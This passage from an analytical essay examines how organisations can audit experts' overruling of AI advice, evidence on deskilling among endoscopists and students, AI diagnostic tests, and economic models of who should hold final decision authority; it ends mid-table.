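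The radiologists kept nearly all their real authority but were less accurate than the AI they were overruling, while the endoscopists gave up about half of the disputed decisions and became more accurate. An organisation therefore needs separate measures of who decides and whether the decisions are good, though it can calculate both from the same log.

Both sets of figures are less precise than they look. The endoscopists gave their first answers in a separate session at least two weeks earlier, so they would have changed some of them without any advice. When the endoscopist and the AI were both right or both wrong, the final answer still switched between right and wrong in 5% of cases, compared with 1% in the knee study. The endoscopists also found the AI's output unclear, or missed it, in about 71 of the 504 videos. The 73% accuracy figure counts all of these as AI errors, and without them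 accuracy was 85%. The 36% yield rate therefore includes some cases in which the AI gave no clear answer. In the knee study, the published counts add up to 1,548 readings, but 12 radiologists reading 120 scans each would have produced 1,440.

### When expert and AI together beat either alone

Complementarity means that expert and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Campagner and colleagues worked out when this happens. In the simplest version, the final decision always stands when the expert and the AI agree, and two conditions must then hold:

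P(101) > P(010) and P(011) > P(100)

The first condition is that when the expert disagrees with the AI and keeps their own answer, the expert is more often right than wrong. Each 101 is an AI error that the expert prevented, and each 010 is a correct AI answer that the expert rejected, so the pair beats the AI exactly when this condition holds. The second condition is that when the expert switches to the AI's answer, the AI is more often right than wrong. The pair beats the expert exactly when this condition holds. The radiologists met the second condition (46 against 21) but not the first (202 against 238). The endoscopists met both.

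People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share. To allow for this, the general version compares both differences with the net harm from such changes:

P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001) and P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

Three of the seven medical studies met the conditions.

| Study | AI | Expert alone | AI alone | Expert with AI | Switch rate | Yield rate | Better than both? |
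|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% | No |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% | No |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% | No |
| Endoscopy, severity of colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% | Yes |
| Colorectal endoscopy | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% | Yes |
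| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% | Yes |

The AI was more accurate than the doctors in all four studies that failed, and less accurate in all three that succeeded. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". In their account, a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, so the pair does not benefit from what the human knows.

The counts don't fit that explanation well. In the four failures, the doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and they gave way to wrong advice at most 15% of the time. They did worse than the AI because they too often kept their own answer when it was wrong, which is under-reliance.

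Much of the pattern is arithmetic, because a veto helps less as the AI becomes more accurate. The doctors who rated colitis had the same 34% switch rate as those who looked for inflammation, and a worse yield rate. They still beat their AI, because it was less accurate than they were.

The right remedy depends on the diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues suggest slowing people down, for example by having them commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, but all seven studies already did this. They also suggest training people on examples of AI errors, which could help a department whose log shows many 100s. A department with many 010s, like the knee radiologists, needs to learn when the AI is right.

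Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, meaning the researchers set their accuracy in advance. A simulated AI may err on different cases from a real one, and it may give doctors fewer of the clues that the endoscopists used. Both studies with a real AI achieved complementarity, but two studies are too few to show that realism was the reason. The colorectal result is also less secure than the table suggests. When software rather than doctors interpreted the AI's output, and unclear outputs still counted as errors, the AI scored 79.3%, just below the 80.2% the doctors achieved with its help.

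### Comparing two arrangements on 1,000 cases

An organisation can use the same counts to compare two ways of using an AI. Suppose that its experts and its AI have each judged 1,000 cases independently. Both were right in 670, only the AI was right in 170, only the expert was right in 90, and both were wrong in 70. The expert alone therefore gets 760 right and the AI alone gets 840. If shared answers stand, the number of correct final decisions is

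670 + switch rate × 170 + (1 − yield rate) × 90

| | Switch rate | Yield rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ignores the AI | 0 | 0 | 760 |
| Expert always follows the AI | 1 | 1 | 840 |
| First arrangement | 0.6 | 0.3 | 835 |
| Second arrangement | 0.7 | 0.15 | about 866 |
| Expert always picks the right side | 1 | 0 | 930 |

The first arrangement might be an advisor and the second a sparring partner, or both might be the same advisor with different displays. The rates are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not findings about advisors or sparring partners. An organisation has to measure its own rates.

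The first arrangement produces 75 more correct decisions than the experts make unaided, but five fewer than using the AI's answers unchanged. A manager who compared it only with the unaided experts would call it a success and miss the loss from giving the experts the final say. With a yield rate of 0.3, the switch rate would have to be above about 63% for the experts to improve on the AI.

In this example, raising the switch rate by ten percentage points adds 17 correct decisions, while lowering the yield rate by ten points adds nine. These figures would be reversed if only the expert were right in 170 cases and only the AI in 90. An organisation whose AI is better than its staff may therefore gain more from helping staff recognise good advice than from warning them about bad advice.

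The second arrangement may also take longer. If it needs four more minutes a case, 1,000 cases take about 67 extra hours and produce about 30 more correct decisions, or about 2.2 hours for each extra correct decision. If staff spent the four minutes only on the 260 cases where the two opinions differ, each extra correct decision would take about 34 minutes.

Small organisations will struggle to measure these rates. Even with 1,000 cases, the yield rate depends on the 90 in which only the expert was right, and a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate of about 20% to 40%. A firm that reviews 100 contracts a year would have about nine such cases, and would learn more by reading those files than by calculating a percentage. A larger organisation should assign cases to the two arrangements at random, because staff might otherwise save the harder ones for whichever method they trust more.

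### When nobody knows the right answer

For many professional decisions, nobody ever finds out whether they were right. If the pump company signs and nobody makes a claim for ten years, the clause may have been safe or the company may have been lucky. Even in medicine, later evidence can mislead. Goldsmith-Pinkham looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot against the AI's advice. In 54% of those later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may have dissolved some of the clots in the meantime.

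A panel of experts can judge a sample of cases instead, without knowing which answer came from the AI. The sample should include some cases where the expert and the AI agreed, since otherwise the panel would miss errors that both made.

An organisation can still measure the AI's influence when it doesn't know the right answers. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index that compares how closely the expert's answers match the AI's before and after the advice, correcting for chance matches. The index was about zero for the knee radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists who read spinal X-rays. Such an index measures how far the AI moves experts' answers, but not whether it moves them towards the right ones.

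Even when the right answer is reliably known, some errors are more serious than others. Reverberi and colleagues found that experienced endoscopists were worse at resisting wrong advice than inexperienced ones. The experienced doctors were more willing to accept a false warning that a growth was an adenoma, which Reverberi and colleagues interpret as prudence, since missing an adenoma is worse than raising a false alarm. An audit should therefore count misses and false alarms separately.

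### How the audit changes the work

When an audit asks staff for their own judgement first, they assess every case before seeing the AI's answer. If they normally see the AI's answer first, the audit does not measure how they usually work.

The difference can be large. Cabitza and colleagues found that the knee radiologists were more accurate on the 120 scans they read with the AI's advice shown first. In a companion experiment on heart traces, doctors in the AI-first group got about 82% right, compared with 63% to 69% in the human-first group after advice. Both experiments show that an organisation can't assume that adding a first judgement to its procedure will change nothing else, though neither shows that AI-first is better in general.

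One solution is to ask for a first judgement in only a random tenth of cases. Another is to hide the AI's answer in some cases while the system still records it, which Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call silent deployment in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. The organisation can then compare decisions made with and without the answer visible to estimate how far the AI shifts decisions overall. Nobody has to write down an extra answer, but the organisation can't tell which individual decisions the AI changed.

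A single audit also goes out of date, as the radiologists' falling rejection rate suggests. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI and other algorithms that assist people, and only 51 considered that behaviour might change with repeated use. They propose introducing the system to different people at different times. The organisation can then compare people who have used it for months with first-time users at the same time, and the difference between their results is the effect of habit. Without new users for comparison, it might mistake the effect of a change in the cases for a change in how staff behave.

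### Influence that comes before the first judgement

The first judgement is logged as the expert's own, even if an AI's summary or shortlist has already shaped it. If the lawyer writes "sign" after reading an AI summary that omits the duty to report faults, and the AI also recommends signing, the audit records two matching opinions and no AI influence.

Framing can also change what people believe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people wrote with help from a chatbot. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot had suggested.

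An organisation can detect this by having some experts prepare a case from the original documents and others prepare the same case from the AI's summary, then comparing their first judgements. If lawyers who read the whole contract object to the reporting duty and those who read the summary don't, the summary is partly determining the decision.

### Searching conversations for surrendered judgement

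When experts consult a chatbot, the conversation is often the only record. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) show in *Who's in Charge?* how to search such conversations on a large scale. They used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions that depended on their own values.

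Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner and appeared to send the AI's messages word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others treated the AI as an authority and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

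Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They also stress that, by their definition, deferring to an AI isn't disempowering when the advice is good and fits the person's own values. Since these were consumer conversations, the rates can't be applied to hospitals or law firms.

A law firm could still use the method by having a model search its logs for conversations in which a lawyer asked the AI to make the decision, gave no view of her own and asked no follow-up question. The firm could then compare the AI's answer with the advice that went to the client. A close match would only be a reason to look further, because the lawyer may have checked everything without typing anything.

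Somebody has to read the flagged conversations, because a search for something rare produces mostly false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 is a real problem and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about ten false alarms for every real case. Staff should also know that the firm runs such searches, or they may move their questions to a private account.

Asking staff whether they are happy with the AI would be easier but could be misleading. Among the conversations that Claude users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A lawyer who has stopped forming her own view might also rate the system highly, so the firm should check a sample of her files as well.

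## Protecting professional skill under each role

An audit measures how well experts overrule an AI now, but whether they can still do so in five years depends partly on which parts of the work they keep doing themselves. The lawyer understood the exclusion in the pump company's insurance policy because she had read many such policies. If an AI reads every policy for her from now on, she will still have the right to reject its advice, but she may no longer be able to tell when she should.

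In Aghion and Tirole's model, an expert who loses skill is less likely to form a well-founded view of her own. In the earlier example she did so in one case out of five, and the AI's recommendation settled 72% of cases. If lack of practice meant she did so in only one case out of ten, the AI's recommendation would settle 81%. Checking would also take her more effort, so she would have more reason to skip it and would get even less practice. How she divides the thinking with the AI today therefore affects who can hold real authority later.

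### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and learning it wrong

The Rising Researcher Academy newsletter article *Half using AI is worse than not using it at all* takes its terms for the possible harms from a review by Abdulnour and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. "Deskilling" means losing a skill, "never-skilling" means failing to develop it, and "mis-skilling" means picking up wrong habits from an AI's errors or biases.

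A senior lawyer who stops reading policies risks deskilling. Her trainee, who has only seen AI summaries of them, risks never-skilling. If the trainee also wrongly learns from the AI that courts never enforce unlimited indemnities, that is mis-skilling, which may be the hardest of the three to notice because the trainee feels competent.

### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software then switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so doctors kept working both with and without it. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience.

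Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and there was still a fall after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

After AI was introduced, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the doctor had AI, but the study did not randomise patients between the earlier and later periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.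 Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel would help to settle this, but Budzyń and colleagues had none.

The fall was also uneven. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%, though this difference could be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they were highest to begin with, as one would expect if those initial rates were partly luck.

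*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, in line with the main result. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, but they are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

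Even if the detection rate did fall, the doctors might not have lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when it is off. Reduced effort and lost skill would both lower the detection rate, but a doctor who is looking less hard can look harder tomorrow, while one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma needs retraining. Replying to letters to the journal from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other doctors, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

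### Results from Norway and Japan

Two other studies did not find the same fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures count patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, while the Polish ones count patients with an adenoma.

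| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but were not significantly better afterwards than before. Their final rate of 36.3% looks like an improvement mainly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates performed only 56 of the 476 later colonoscopies. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly at any stage. The plausible range for their change excludes a fall as large as the Polish study's main estimate, but not a smaller one.

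Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while they were using it. If they gave it little attention, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, covers 4,712 patients seen from 2021 to 2023 at a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. It found no decline in detection during procedures done without AI. As in Poland, AI and non-AI procedures ran side by side, so this result counts against the idea that alternating between the two is what harms performance. But doctors normally improve over three years, which could have hidden a small loss.

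On balance, this evidence suggests that endoscopists don't suffer a large, lasting loss of skill. A temporary drop when the AI is off is still possible. All three studies concern spotting growths on a screen, and other skills, such as judging a contract, could decline faster or slower.

### Evidence from other work and from students

Outside medicine, the evidence is less direct. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that novice software engineers who used AI worked faster but developed their skills less. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did better on data-science tasks when they had generative AI, but that result doesn't show what they had learned. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* discusses a survey of 319 knowledge workers, but self-reports about thinking can't establish how well people would work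 unaided. None of these studies tested lawyers, so applying them to the indemnity case is an inference.

Most experiments on never-skilling use students. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used AI averaged 89% on a programming assessment, compared with 69% for those who didn't. Two days later, the AI group scored 39% on a test of what they remembered, and the other group scored 52%.

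More often, students who use AI later do about as well without it as other students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a programming experiment in which AI greatly improved performance during training but made no detectable difference on an unaided test immediately afterwards. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who got AI support earlier earned higher homework marks but did not do significantly better in an exam without it. A supervisor who judges trainees by their AI-assisted work could therefore mistake the AI's contribution for the trainees' own progress.

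AI can also teach people to do the work themselves. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, some participants had full AI assistance for the first 15 cases and then lost it. They diagnosed 87.7% of the later cases correctly, compared with 77.8% for participants who never had AI. Those who had seen only highlighted nodules and a probability of cancer reached 82.4%. Seeing examples the AI had labelled apparently taught participants what to look for. The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last in a job where the AI is always available.

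The same process could teach people the AI's mistakes. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students explanations from an AI. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy. This shows that students accept false explanations, a first step towards mis-skilling. Researchers would have to test the students again later, without AI, to show that they had learned the mistakes.

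### Does sparring build skill?

Herrmann sees sparring mainly as training, though it may be too simple to say that sparring builds skill while tools and advice erode it. Because the lawyer forms her own view before sparring, she practises every stage of the decision. An advisor lets her skip most of those stages. With a tool, she still frames and weighs the question but gets less practice at searching and drafting.

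Bihorac describes the experiment that comes closest to testing this claim, which Fan and colleagues ran with fourth-year medical students in China and reported in a 2026 preprint. One AI gave answers on request, while another asked students to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the researchers withdrew both AIs, the students worked on a difficult case alone.

| How students had worked at the start | Correct diagnosis |
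|---|---|
| AI that only asked about their reasoning | 24.6% |
| AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

The ranking supports AI that asks questions over AI that gives answers, but the test was a single case. If the 389 students analysed were in three equal groups, the gap between the two kinds of AI amounts to about 13 students, and another case could have produced a different order. The analysis left out 107 of the 496 students whom Fan and colleagues randomised. Students who could get answers from the AI did no worse than those who worked alone, which doesn't fit the claim that advice erodes skill.

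Other experiments give sparring less support. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) cites one that compared an unrestricted programming assistant with a tutor that was not allowed to write code. Both raised students' scores on the task without increasing what they learned. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes another in which neither unrestricted nor guided access to AI changed results on an exam taken without AI.

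A 2025 trial with school students was more favourable to tutors that withhold answers. *Why AI Should Sometimes Refuse to Give You the Answer*, an article on the blog of the vendor iatroX, reports that an unrestricted chatbot lowered students' later exam scores in the trial. A version that gave hints and questions did not lower them, though preventing harm is a weaker result than building skill.

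None of these systems was a full sparring partner, because none waited for a qualified expert to decide and then argued against the decision. The strongest reason to expect sparring to preserve skill is the work the expert does before the AI joins in. But any arrangement in which the human goes first requires that work, including one in which the AI only gives a second opinion afterwards. These experiments did not test whether the AI's objections teach the expert anything more.

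### Keeping skills in use

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that experts schedule "AI-off" practice, either in routine work or in simulations. This is a sensible precaution, but it is unclear how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If their skill did decline, working unaided almost half the time was not enough to prevent it.

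Practicing with the AI off can also deprive a patient or client of useful help, but using old cases avoids this problem. The lawyer could review a contract the firm handled years ago, write her advice, and then compare it with what the firm's specialists found at the time. Without this feedback, practice may only make her faster at repeating a mistake.

Having the AI ask before it answers fits more easily into ordinary work. For the indemnity, it could ask the lawyer which losses the insurance covers and what would change her mind, and withhold its own view until she replied. Fan's result supports this for students. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), some of the 297 participants used a system of this kind on a first task, and all of them then did a second task with AI. Those who had used the system wrote clearer and better-organised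 requests on the second task, scoring 14.4 out of 39 compared with 11.1 for the others. They had become better at directing an AI, but the comparison doesn't show whether they could do more without one.

Asking doctors for their own judgment before showing them the AI's may reduce accuracy in the short term, since doctors in Everett's trial who saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well as those who formed their own first. A department could accept that risk in cases that aren't urgent, especially for trainees.

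An organisation also needs to track unaided performance, because AI-assisted results can hide a decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends measuring clinicians both with and without AI, and van de Sande and colleagues would audit the two separately. The Polish figures show why measurement should begin before the AI is introduced. After its introduction, detection was 2.9 points higher with AI than without it, and a centre that only then started measuring would have seen just this apparent benefit. But AI-assisted detection was also 3.1 points lower than detection before the introduction, though that difference could be due to chance.

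Tracking unaided skill requires more cases than many organisations have. A centre would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. For one doctor with 100 colonoscopies, a measured rate of 28% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 37%. Small departments should pool their results and avoid using them to rank individuals.

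A law firm will rarely have enough comparable contracts even for that. It could instead give its lawyers the same few past contracts every year, each with known problems, and have a colleague read their answers. If several lawyers miss an exclusion that they used to catch, they can practise spotting it. The firm should replace the contracts regularly so that nobody learns the answers.

### Skills that may lapse

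Some skills aren't worth this effort. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when AI reliably takes over part of a task, experts practise that part less and attend to other things. An endoscopist who spends less effort scanning every frame for polyps could concentrate on examining the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift safe as long as people keep the abilities they need when the AI is missing, degraded or misleading.

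The argument is reasonable, but they also say the Polish study shows doctors already reallocating their attention. That study measured what doctors found and contains no evidence that they used the spare attention for something better.

Earlier technologies give some support to a relaxed view. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) points out that calculators and spreadsheets saved a great deal of work without the loss of knowledge that it found with generative AI. People delegated the arithmetic and kept control of the reasoning, whereas someone who accepts an AI's answer with little scrutiny delegates both. This suggests that delegating a narrow task is less risky than delegating the judgement it supports.

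An organisation can decide which skills to protect by asking who would notice if the AI made a mistake. A lawyer can safely forget how to format a citation, because software or a colleague can easily check it. It is much harder to notice when the AI misses a relevant case, even though searching for case law seems just as routine, so her firm might have a few people, rather than everyone, practise legal research regularly.

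An expert who can veto the AI's advice should keep comparing policy exclusions with indemnity clauses herself, because her veto depends on that skill. Her trainee has to learn it before he or she can safely rely on an AI summary. Otherwise the firm will eventually promote someone who has the right to reject the AI's advice but has never practised the skill needed to judge it.

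## Deciding whether the human should keep the final say when the AI is more accurate

Suppose an AI advises 1,000 clients on whether to sign a contract, and 960 of its answers are right. A lawyer with the final say reviews them all. She corrects 30 of the 40 mistakes but also overrules 48 of the right answers, or 5%. As a result, 942 clients get the right advice, 18 fewer than if she had left the AI's answers alone.

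She was right on only 30 of the 78 contracts on which she overruled the AI, so 18 more clients got a wrong answer than if she had accepted the AI's answers. A better AI would leave her even fewer mistakes to find. Anyone who wants her to keep the final say needs a reason that justifies those extra errors, or an arrangement that uses her knowledge without causing them.

### How pairs compare with the AI alone

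Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. Human–AI pairs beat humans alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two partners by 0.23. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, pairs beat the stronger partner by 0.46 when that partner was the human, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

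Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update that includes generative AI, found much the same. Pairs beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so most experiments in this field can't show whether the human improved the result or made it worse. Those 171 results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to how a particular department would do.

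The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2025), in *When Humans Add Negative Value*, describes two experiments. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that scored 73% by itself. In the other, people who knew birds well identified species from photographs. They scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Malone's explanation is that people who are better than the AI at a task also know better when to trust it.

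### Microsoft's diagnostic system and other recent tests

Doctors now often do worse than AI in tests of diagnosis. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency department cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs whose condition worsened. The medical team suspected that the patient's medication wasn't working, but the AI correctly pointed instead to a history of lupus in the patient's records.

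In a larger test from Microsoft, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. A language model with access to the full case answers each request, and makes up a plausible result if the published case doesn't include the test. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. Microsoft's system has one language model play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who blocks expensive tests that would reveal little.

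In the 2025 preprint, 21 generalist doctors diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the doctors had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* in October 2026, partly meets this objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors scored 36% on the difficult cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, while Microsoft's system scored 83%. References closed 14 points of the 61-point gap. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The comparison did not include specialist teams.

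This is strong evidence that an AI can diagnose more accurately than a generalist working alone, even when the AI has to decide what to ask. Earlier tests had mostly supplied the relevant facts. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft says in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

But the simulated patient still answers in clear clinical language and never forgets a symptom. The 304 difficult cases were also all diagnostic puzzles, even when the disease was common, so the results don't show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. They also don't show how well a doctor using the system would do, or whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and doctors will assess them independently.

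Naming the disease is also only part of the work. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models did well on final diagnoses but worse at listing the conditions a doctor should consider along the way. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) describes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those chosen by physicians. Microsoft's system, which includes a "doctor" whose job is to limit costs, spent about 20% less than physicians in the 2025 version of the test. An AI's spending therefore depends partly on its instructions for balancing cost against the risk of missing something.

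### What happened to human–computer chess teams

People who favour keeping a human in charge used to cite chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for about a decade afterwards the best chess came from humans and computers playing together. In 2005 a team called ZackS, which had no strong human player, won a tournament against grandmasters who also used computers. Nielsen writes that the team played whatever the computer recommended, but in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) Kasparov credits two amateurs with great skill in directing three computers.

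That advantage has since disappeared. Nielsen cites a 2024 analysis in which grandmasters who departed from the computer's moves lowered their win rate by about 1%. But in chess, all the relevant facts are on the board and everyone agrees what counts as winning. A lawyer, by contrast, may know something the AI doesn't, and two clients with identical contracts may want different things.

### Facts the AI doesn't have

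The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a fact that should override a prediction. A formula might reliably predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Campagner and colleagues describe such "broken leg" cases as relatively uncommon. Experts tend to think they have found one more often than they really have. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to override statistical predictions spoiled more of them than they corrected.

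Because nobody can list every broken leg in advance, the expert needs the power to overrule the AI on any case. But she should use it only when she can name a fact the AI is missing. If a director of the pump-software company mentions on the phone that the insurer is about to cancel the policy, the lawyer should reject advice that relies on that policy. Often she can tell the AI the new fact and ask again, which may remove the disagreement. If she only feels uneasy about the AI's answer, she should investigate further before overruling it.

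### Parsons and Rodman on accountability

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two doctors who co-authored Goh's trial of GPT-4, accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records. But their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* argues that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

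They argue that treatment often has no single correct answer. Guidelines come from trials whose participants may differ from the patient being treated. That patient might have several illnesses or care about something the trial never measured. Somebody has to choose which risks the patient should accept, and "someone must answer for that deviation" when the choice departs from the guidelines.

The same is true of the indemnity. Suppose the contract brings in £400,000 a year, and the AI is exactly right that signing it carries a 1% chance each year of a claim that would bankrupt the pump-software company. The forecast still can't settle whether the owners should accept that risk, because that depends on how much they would mind losing the company.

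However, this gives the owners the final say, and gives the lawyer no special right to overrule the AI on the facts. Her job is to find out what they want and make sure they understand the choice. She would need to choose for them only if they couldn't, as a doctor sometimes must for an unconscious patient. So when the answer depends on someone's preferences, a human should decide, usually the client or patient rather than the expert.

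Parsons and Rodman also argue that a doctor who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choice would preserve their relationship if things went badly. They add that she owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, a doctor who approves an AI's treatment plan in four minutes barely owns the decision, and her signature mainly determines who gets the blame.

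Someone must bear responsibility, but that doesn't by itself require a human to decide every case. A hospital or a developer can pay compensation, explain what happened and change the rules. A doctor's personal accountability justifies giving her a veto on each case only if it leads her to decide better. It might lead her to decide worse, since a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order tests mainly to protect herself.

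### When authority motivates people to investigate

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's economic model of formal and real authority to show how giving a person the final say could improve decisions. An organisation chooses in advance whether an expert or an AI will decide. The AI discovers the best option for the organisation with probability E, at no cost. The expert discovers what the options are worth with probability e, but a higher e takes more effort. Whichever has the final say uses its own knowledge if it has any and otherwise follows the other's recommendation. If neither has learned anything, none of the options goes ahead.

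The expert and the organisation don't want exactly the same thing. Let B be the organisation's gain from its best option. The expert's favourite option gives the organisation only a share α of that gain. Similarly, the organisation's best option gives the expert only a share β of what she would get from her own favourite. The organisation can then expect

expert decides: e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B

AI decides: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

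In this model, letting the expert decide can benefit the organisation only if it changes how hard she works. If her effort were the same in both arrangements, the outcomes would differ only when both she and the AI knew the options, and the organisation would then prefer the AI's choice.

Athey and colleagues describe an expert without authority as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". In their model, when the AI decides, her knowledge matters only if the AI has learned nothing. Her return on extra effort is therefore (1 − E)·b, where E is the chance that the AI learns something and b is what she gains from her favourite option. When she decides, her knowledge always counts, and if she learns nothing, she may have to settle for the AI's recommendation, which gives her β·b on average. Her return is then (1 − E·β)·b, which is larger whenever β is below 1.

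Suppose a law firm handles 1,000 contracts, and the best advice on each is worth £1,000 to the firm. The AI finds it 70% of the time, so E is 0.7. The lawyer's preferred advice is worth nearly as much to the firm (α = 0.95), but she gets only half as much satisfaction from the AI's preferred advice as from her own (β = 0.5). To keep the arithmetic simple, let b be 1 and her cost of effort be e²/2, so she works until e equals her return on extra effort.

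| | Lawyer decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
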